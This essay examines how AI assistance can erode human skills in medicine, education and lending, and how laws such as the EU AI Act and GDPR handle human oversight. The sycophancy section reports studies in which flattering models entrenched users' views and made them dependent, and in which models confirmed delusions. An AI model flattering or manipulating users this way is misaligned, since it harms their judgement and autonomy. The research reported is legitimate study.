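*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

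| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, however, the results are consistent with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

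Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the software, since it did not improve their results and some found its sound signal disturbing.

The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian figures exclude polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the introduction of AI as before (0.063 and 0.062), so the growths they missed may have been mainly small ones, which the Norwegian study would not have counted. If so, the harm to patients would be smaller than a fall of 6 points suggests. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the Polish data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half.

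*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, comparing 4,712 matched patients over three years. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors examined them. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, describes this as reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team. Three years of ordinary experience could also have offset some loss of skill.

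*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients were matched but not randomised, so those examined without AI may have had more cancers. If the letter is right, the harm occurs while the AI is on, as with the cancers that British mammogram readers missed. A test of doctors' skill without AI would not detect it.

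The Polish result is therefore a serious warning, but later studies have neither confirmed it nor ruled it out. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Researchers could, for example, introduce AI at randomly chosen centres six months before the others and compare the two groups' unaided detection on the same dates. A change in national screening would then affect both groups.

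### Pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

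Manual flying skills can also fade. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared manual approaches in a simulator and found that pilots with less recent practice, typically those on long-haul routes, flew less precisely. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

By analogy, Casner and colleagues' result suggests that after years of confirming recommendations, an officer at the bank might still calculate a repayment correctly but fail to see that the caterer's winter losses are seasonal. However, a pilot supervises a flight for hours, whereas an officer may spend a minute on each loan, and no study has established that skills fade in the same order in both jobs.

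### Learning with an answer at hand

Harm to learners is easier to demonstrate, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI and then test them without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports such an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took a test without help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

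| AI used during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The pupils with GPT Base solved more problems during practice but learned less from them. They did not realise this, and a teacher who looked only at their practice work would have thought they were doing well.

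GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but the experiment does not show exactly why, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers, and its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, so it also had reliable answers to work from. GPT Tutor did not improve learning, since pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores but then did about as well on the test as pupils who had used no AI. The tests came directly after practice, so they did not measure how much pupils remembered months later.

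Adults who already know a profession can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, report a trial in which 52 programmers were given tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to supervise a coding agent. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

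Within the AI group, programmers who asked for explanations tended to score better than those who had the assistant write the code. Asking for explanations may therefore help people learn while using AI, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The study also had few participants, so the size of the average loss is uncertain.

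The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had results similar to those of the pupils with GPT Tutor. Their detection rate rose by almost 8 percentage points with AI, but once the AI was removed, the rate was not significantly higher than before they had used it. This is not clear evidence that they learned from the AI, though some performed very few colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

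This difference between assisted performance and learning is easy to overlook. Oettl and colleagues describe radiology residents who made fewer errors when scoring chest X-rays with an AI tool and agreed with one another 22% more closely. They call this upskilling, but improvement with the tool does not show that the residents would score X-rays better without it, just as the pupils' high practice scores did not show that they had learned mathematics.

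### When people stop using their own judgement

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

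On these figures, people with access to the chatbot would do better on average if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, so consulting it was often sensible. The greater danger is the added confidence, because a loan officer who confidently accepts a wrong answer has no reason to phone the caterer, as an unsure one might.

The experiments show what people do while a chatbot is available, but they do not establish any lasting loss of judgement. The same limit applies to a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite as initial evidence, in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. People may well think less during a task when a machine does part of it, but researchers have to test them again without the machine to find lasting harm.

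Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closer to testing a lasting effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Participants had a slight bias towards "more sad", which they answered about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then judged the faces before seeing the algorithm's answers, and these initial judgements gradually became more biased too. Interaction with other people did not have this effect.

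A bank could create a similar loop. Suppose its officers refuse caterers slightly too often. A model trained on their decisions may recommend refusing them even more often, and a new officer who sees its recommendations every day may come to regard seasonal income as a bad sign. If the bank then trains the next model on his decisions, the bias can grow again. A skill test might not reveal this, because the officer can still read accounts and has only changed how he interprets them. Repayment records might not reveal it either, since they leave out the applicants he refused.

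Flattery shifts users' judgement towards what they already believe. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real personal conflict with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a user's beliefs, values or actions were becoming less their own, for example because the model confirmed a delusion or wrote a personal message that the user sent unchanged. They found severe potential for such "disempowerment" in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and users tended to rate these conversations favourably. A service with ten million conversations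 a day could still have thousands of such cases a day. However, an AI model classified the conversations, and a transcript seldom shows what the user believed beforehand or did afterwards.

### Will people adapt as they did to calculators?

Oettl and colleagues argue that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems and that AI will do the same for doctors. Evidence supports part of this comparison. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside traditional teaching generally kept or improved their pen-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hinder average pupils, perhaps because they were still learning basic arithmetic. These results are consistent with a distinction between experts who hand over a skill they already have and learners who have yet to acquire it.

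But a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user rarely needs arithmetic to catch its mistakes. A language model can recommend refusing the caterer for a plausible but false reason, and the officer needs to understand the caterer's accounts to notice the error. The calculator precedent is therefore more convincing for tasks that AI does almost perfectly than for tasks where people have to supervise it.

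Oettl and colleagues also expect doctors to use the time they save for reasoning, practical skills and patients. So far, the savings have sometimes been small. They describe a trial of 238 physicians in which one AI program for writing medical notes cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% and another made no significant difference. Even when a program saves time, the hospital may use that time to schedule more patients.

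They add that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when AI fully automates a task. The Polish study, though uncertain, is evidence against this view, because the software only marked suspected growths and the doctors did everything else. The school experiment is stronger evidence against it, because pupils learned less with an assistant they were free to ignore.

### Is a skill that nobody needs a loss?

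If AI does a job better than people ever did, losing the ability to do it by hand may be acceptable. One test is whether people with AI now do better than people without AI did before. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors passed this test, with 39.5% using AI against 31.9% before. The Polish doctors did not. They found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, down from 28.4% before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

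For the bank, the arithmetic favours this objection more than one might expect. Suppose, as before, that the officer is right in 80% of cases alone and 88.5% with the system. After three years his unaided accuracy falls to 70%. If the system is unavailable for a share p of his cases, his average accuracy is:

88.5% × (1 − p) + 70% × p

His overall accuracy stays above the original 80% unless the system is down for about 46% or more of his cases. Loss of skill may also make him worse at catching the system's mistakes. If he now accepts 90% of its wrong advice instead of 70%, his accuracy with the system falls from 88.5% to 86.5%, still well above what he achieved alone.

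The average doesn't show that many losses can come at once, though. A software update might make the system wrong about every restaurant, and if all the bank's officers had lost the skill, nobody there would recognise the pattern. Pilots need manual skill on very few flights, but on those flights they have no substitute for it. The bank also needs people who can teach trainees and check whether a new model is better than the old one. It has to decide which skills it would need in an emergency and how many people must have them, but it doesn't have to preserve every skill in every officer.

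Some old skills may not be worth preserving. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) argues that precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk, changes what doctors have to recognise. A doctor could keep every skill she learned as a student and still be unable to explain why two patients with the same diagnosis need different treatment. Having her practise only the old diagnostic categories would preserve the wrong skills.

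### Working without AI and rotating staff

Regular work without AI is the most common proposal. The Decoder reports that Omer Ahmad of University College London, commenting on the Polish study, recommends practice sessions without AI and monitoring of performance. There is good evidence that skills fade without practice, but the direct evidence that regular work without AI prevents this is mixed. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet detection fell. The Japanese centre had AI in only half of its rooms and saw no decline. If AI caused the fall in Poland, alternating between days with and without AI was not enough to prevent it.

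How people practise may matter as much as how often. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so she can keep repeating the same careless inspection. The hospital could record her unaided procedures, run the software on the recordings afterwards and show her any growth she missed. The pilots' results suggest that the bank's officer should work through whole files, from the first bank statement to the decision, because mental skills may fade before routine ones. Both proposals are reasonable inferences but would need testing.

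Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to protect attention, but it could also provide longer breaks from AI. A bank might move each officer for three months a year to a branch that decides loans by hand. The closest evidence that this would preserve skill is the Norwegian study, in which doctors did about as well after the removal of AI as before. But no comparison group continued to use AI, so the break may have made no difference. Rotation would also do little for a trainee who has never learned to decide loans, unless someone at the other branch teaches her.

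### Tutoring designs

Tutoring designs have better support, because Bastani and colleagues compared one with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised experiment. A bank could set up its system to ask a trainee what she makes of the caterer's winter losses, give a hint if she overlooks the spring recovery, and show its recommendation only after she has decided. The system would also need worked solutions from experienced officers, since the tutor in the experiment had worked solutions to draw on. The evidence suggests that this design would do less harm than a system that gives the answer at once, but not that trainees would learn more than they do in ordinary training without AI.

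A tutor also works only if learners use it. A pupil who wants to finish her homework can open another chatbot that gives the answer, and developers have commercial reasons to offer one. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, propose models that give critical feedback and encourage users to disengage, but they doubt that companies will adopt such designs without regulation, because reduced use would lower their revenue.

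They also found that AI researchers pay little attention to the problem. Among roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on harm to cognition or mental health and none on deskilling. Their keyword search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed some work, and medical and educational researchers publish elsewhere. Still, the people who design AI systems have apparently done little to test whether their designs preserve users' skills.

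### Testing people without AI

An organisation can check whether its staff are losing skill by testing them without AI, preferably starting before it introduces the system. Routine results are a poor substitute. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's adenoma detection rate, a hospital would need about 825 of her unaided colonoscopies from before it introduced AI and as many from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first three months, and at that pace the hospital would need nearly five years of data for each period.

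Testing people on cases with known answers makes better use of their time. Airlines check pilots in simulators, where an instructor can simulate the failure of an instrument that might never fail in service. A bank could give 20 officers 50 old applications each, without the system's advice, and repeat the test every year with different cases of similar difficulty. If the group's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the bank could measure that fall to within about 4 percentage points, using the 1,000 decisions in each test. Fifty cases are too few to judge a single officer reliably, so the bank should first use the results to judge how it has arranged the work, and give longer tests to officers who seem to be struggling.

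The case for such tests rests on ordinary statistics and on practice in aviation. No trial among the studies here compares organisations that test unaided skill with organisations that don't. Testing alone also doesn't restore lost skill. If the officers' scores fall, the bank has to give them more whole files to decide, with feedback, and accept that they will handle fewer loans while they relearn the work. It also has to keep the test up to date, or officers will practise for the kinds of loans made ten years ago. Because people may work harder in a test than in their daily work, a good score shows that an officer can still judge the caterer's accounts, but not that he opens them when the system has already given him an answer.

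## Legal duties and responsibility for human oversight

The loan officer's name is on the letter refusing the caterer a loan, so her complaint will reach him first, even if the bank gave him one minute for her application and a summary that left out her spring income. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in his position a moral crumple zone. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

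Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. If that person can't catch the system's errors, the requirement does little to protect the public and mainly gives the organisation someone to blame.

### Who takes the blame

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water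 and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described such systemic problems, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

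Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged its backup driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is a less clear example than the plant's operators because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and it kept the car's built-in emergency braking off while Uber's software was driving.

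People who oversee a system without real influence over it seem to notice their lack of control. In an experiment on a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice. An employer who later reads the log may see only that the overseer was on duty.

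### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green analyses 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that rules requiring human oversight can themselves do harm. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, so the rules don't provide the protection they are meant to. They still make agencies feel safe adopting faulty algorithms, and they make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm because a person officially made the decision.

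Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and present evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval.

On average, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled support Green's doubts, but those in which people were better at the task than the AI do not. An agency whose officials outperform the AI could meet Green's standard by testing them on past cases with known answers. But decisions made without an algorithm may never have been tested this way, so under his proposal an agency could reject a flawed algorithm and keep an even worse procedure. The agency should have to present results for both the algorithm and the existing procedure.

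### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness, hiring staff and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 of the Act is mainly about providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable them to:

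- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system in a safe state

The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest, since a warning did little to protect the students in Skitka's study. A provider might claim to have met it by adding a paragraph to the manual.

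For remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect in a crowd by camera, an additional rule forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check catches far fewer errors if the two people confer. Suppose each checker alone would accept 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will accept only 4%. But if the second knows that the first accepted a match, and therefore accepts 70% of the false ones that reach her, 14% get through. Lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

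The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to believe the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of financial law.

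According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), teams point to an organisation chart and assume it meets the duty to assign oversight. A chart can show that an officer is responsible for checking refusals, but not that the officer has time to do it.

These duties do not apply yet. For uses such as lending and hiring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities as the reason for the amendment. It also weakens a training duty. Companies had to ensure that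 staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### When a human decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies to the caterer's loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

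The bank may not escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an officer sign whatever the software recommends, because courts have looked at what the person actually does. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, argued that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. If the bank almost always refuses applicants with scores like the caterer's 58, that score could therefore fall under Article 22 even though an officer signed the refusal.

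In the same year, an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how qualified they were.

These rulings make it harder to disguise an automated decision as a human one, but they set no minimum review time or override rate. A claimant also has to learn how the company reached its decision before she can argue that the review was a formality. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it.

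### California and Singapore

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. Since January 2026 they have covered technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as loans, hiring and dismissal. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If software ranks a warehouse worker last and a manager dismisses her with one click, the decision still counts as automated. From January 2027, larger companies that dismiss people this way must notify workers beforehand and let them either opt out or appeal to a person.

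The privacy regulations do not ban such dismissals. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and legislators returned to the idea in 2026.

Singapore relies on guidance for its financial industry. According to The Business Times, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) urges banks to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A separate MAS framework details how banks can authorise and record an AI agent's actions and refer them to people. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence in itself, but MAS can consider the breach when assessing how risky a bank is.

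This flexibility suits agents whose tasks keep changing, but it leaves much of the judgement to the bank. Pan, the MongoDB executive who wrote the article, asked a senior leader at a global bank whether the bank could change an agent's mandate in real time as conditions changed. The leader said the question was difficult and required further analysis. Pan accepts that a human checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes, but he expects the bank to be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

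### Conditions for effective oversight

A bank or regulator needs a way to tell real oversight from a formality. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, understand the situation well enough to know when and how to act, have control over her own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk.

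Some researchers argue that a person with power, understanding and self-control is morally responsible. They define a moral crumple zone as someone who takes the blame for a failure without having had all three. They warn that legal responsibility can follow other rules, so a court might still hold such a person liable.

The AI Act covers some of these conditions better than others:

| Condition | Closest duties in Articles 14 and 26 | How an overseer could still lack it |
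|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Ability to override and stop the system; authority | The chance to override lasts only seconds, or managers ignore overrides |
| Understanding | Knowledge of the system's limits; ability to interpret its output; training | The screen leaves out the evidence about the case |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; necessary support | The work is so dull or tiring that nobody could stay attentive |
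| Fitting motives | None that mentions motives or pay | A bonus depends on closing files quickly |

The gap on motives is the hardest to close with better software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good intentions, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions and judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For monitoring, they ask whether the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. An officer who has never seen the caterer's April statement lacks information, and training him to resist automation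 bias won't provide it.

They also spread oversight over several roles. A radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches for falling accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the model. This division could have helped with the Epic Sepsis Model, whose flaws no doctor could see from her own patients.

The framework includes a template for documenting who does what. Gaube, Langer and colleagues applied it to four uses of AI and found that, in hiring, two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches could create the same problem. The four applications show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

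### A benefits decision that complies on paper

Suppose an agency uses AI to find people who earn too much to receive housing benefit. A cleaner's employer changes payroll companies, and both companies report her wages for March. The software counts the wages twice and recommends stopping her benefit. An official has to confirm the decision before it takes effect.

The official has taken a course on the software that covered automation bias. She has a manual that describes the software's limits, the authority to override it, and a button for doing so. The agency keeps the logs for six months and tells claimants that it uses AI. An auditor with a checklist of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 could mark nearly all of them as met.

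But the official has to close 60 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves her eight minutes for each. Checking someone's wages means phoning the employer, which takes 25 minutes on average. Her screen shows "income above limit" but not the two identical payments that would reveal the mistake. She can confirm the result with one click, but overriding it requires a written report. She confirms it, and the cleaner loses her benefit. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave a doubtful output in place if overriding it requires a report and they think they couldn't justify the override.

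If 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong, the official receives six wrong ones a day. If she has time to check three random cases a day, she catches on average one in 20 of the wrong recommendations. The agency can still truthfully say that a trained official with full authority confirmed every decision.

Once the new duties apply, a court might nevertheless find that the agency had broken the law. Article 26 requires "necessary support", and Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" in Article 14 as setting a minimum standard for oversight. But that standard is not quantified, and neither are the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US military's Directive 3000.09. The court would also hear the case only after a claimant had lost her benefit and managed to challenge the decision.

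Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees a similar risk in the United States, where states such as Maryland and Texas are strengthening their rules on public-sector AI. He reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors later. His essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If he is right, an official who passed an error-detection test in her first month could fail it a year later, so the agency would have to repeat the test.

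### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Agencies can easily count how often officials override the software. Like the approval rate for coding agents, this count is of little use unless the agency also knows how many wrong recommendations officials confirmed.

An audit can estimate what share of the software's errors officials catch. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and officials override 30. An independent auditor examines all 30 cases and finds that the officials were right to override 20. She then examines 400 of the 970 confirmed recommendations, chosen at random, and finds that 33 were wrong. That suggests about 80 errors among all 970, so the officials caught 20 of about 100 errors, or about 20%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 17% and 25%.

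At 25 minutes a case, the audit would take about 180 hours, which a large agency could manage once or twice a year. The auditor should decide each case before she sees the official's decision or the software's recommendation, since either could influence her. Planted errors, like the test images at airports, would give quicker results between audits.

The audit still doesn't show whether catching 20% of errors is enough. In this example, officials prevent 20 wrong decisions and introduce ten, a net reduction of ten wrong decisions in 1,000. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out that regulators lack clear criteria for compliance with oversight rules, and that ordinary evaluation methods may not be sufficient. A regulator could begin by requiring agencies to publish the share of errors their officials catch. This would give the public some of the evidence Green wants it to have, although he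 wants it before the agency adopts the system.

### Output targets, gaming and surveillance

Reviewers are unlikely to catch many errors if their employer rewards them for speed. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who appear less suitable, her duties conflict. The benefits official has a similar conflict, because every phone call puts her further behind on her 60 cases.

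The agency could exempt recommendations to stop a benefit from the daily target, or give them to a team whose manager is not responsible for the backlog. An official who spent 25 minutes on each case would check about 19 a day, so the agency would need roughly three times as many officials. Having the software detect duplicate wage reports would be cheaper and would leave the officials fewer errors to look for. Sterz and colleagues, like Gaube, Langer and colleagues, treat conflicts with other work goals as a threat to oversight, but neither group tested what happens when an employer removes those conflicts.

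A target for overrides could make decisions worse. Suppose the agency thinks its officials are too passive and tells them to override at least 5% of recommendations. A busy official can meet the target by overriding 50 of 1,000 recommendations at random. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, she will on average correct five errors and create 45. Even without a target, some people override a system just to feel needed, according to research cited by Sterz and colleagues. The agency should therefore count correct and incorrect overrides separately. It could also require a short reason for a random sample of both confirmations and overrides, so that disagreeing with the software doesn't always take more work than agreeing.

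Measuring officials' work also means monitoring them, and managers may want to use the records to decide whom to promote or dismiss. As with the loan officers' skill tests, there are often too few cases to judge individuals reliably. If an official catches five of ten planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Results for a whole team are more reliable and less intrusive. Under the AI Act, AI software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance is itself high-risk, so an agency that used it on its reviewers would have to assign people to oversee that system too.

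### Incident reports and liability

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider generally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident to report it. The Act did not apply to OpenAI's Medicare breach, but a similar deadline would have roughly halved the time between the company's discovery of the breach and its report.

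A deadline helps only if somebody recognises an incident. The cleaner's case looks like a routine decision, and even a successful appeal might lead the agency to correct only her payment. Reviewing all successful appeals together would make the agency more likely to notice that a dozen of them involved duplicate wages. The agency could also treat each correct override as a warning, because if officials catch one error in five, they have confirmed an average of four others for each one they catch.

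Liability can give companies a financial reason to look for such patterns. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Suppose a defective AI system misses a tumour, a doctor also overlooks it, and the delay injures the patient. The patient can claim full compensation from the maker, which cannot reduce the claim by blaming the doctor. This rule works against the moral crumple zone, although national law may still allow the maker to recover some of the money from the hospital.

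The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the cleaner or the caterer, whose losses are purely financial. They would have to show a breach of the GDPR, which allows claims for compensation, or rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

Liability is hard to divide between developers and deployers because each controls different causes of the same error. Sánchez notes that an identifiable clinician is responsible for a diagnosis made without AI, whereas responsibility for one made with AI is spread across developers, deployers and users. In the benefits case, the developer could have made the software detect duplicate payments, and the agency set the target of 60 cases. The agency has no reason to give officials more time if only the developer is liable, and the developer has less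 reason to correct the software if only the agency is.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 risks from AI and who was most responsible for addressing them. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey covered AI risks in general and has no legal force, but the experts placed responsibility with people who have more control than the operator closest to an accident.

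Even modest compensation could change how the agency organises its reviews. An official who catches one error in 20 lets through an average of 5.7 wrong decisions a day. At 500 euros per affected claimant, those errors would cost the agency 2,850 euros a day, probably far more than the wages of the two extra officials it would need to check nearly every case. But if only one claimant in 20 applied for compensation, the cost would fall to about 140 euros a day, and the agency would save money by leaving the reviews as they are. Paying compensation automatically whenever an audit finds a wrong decision would prevent this, but it would give the agency a reason to audit fewer cases unless an outside body chose the sample.
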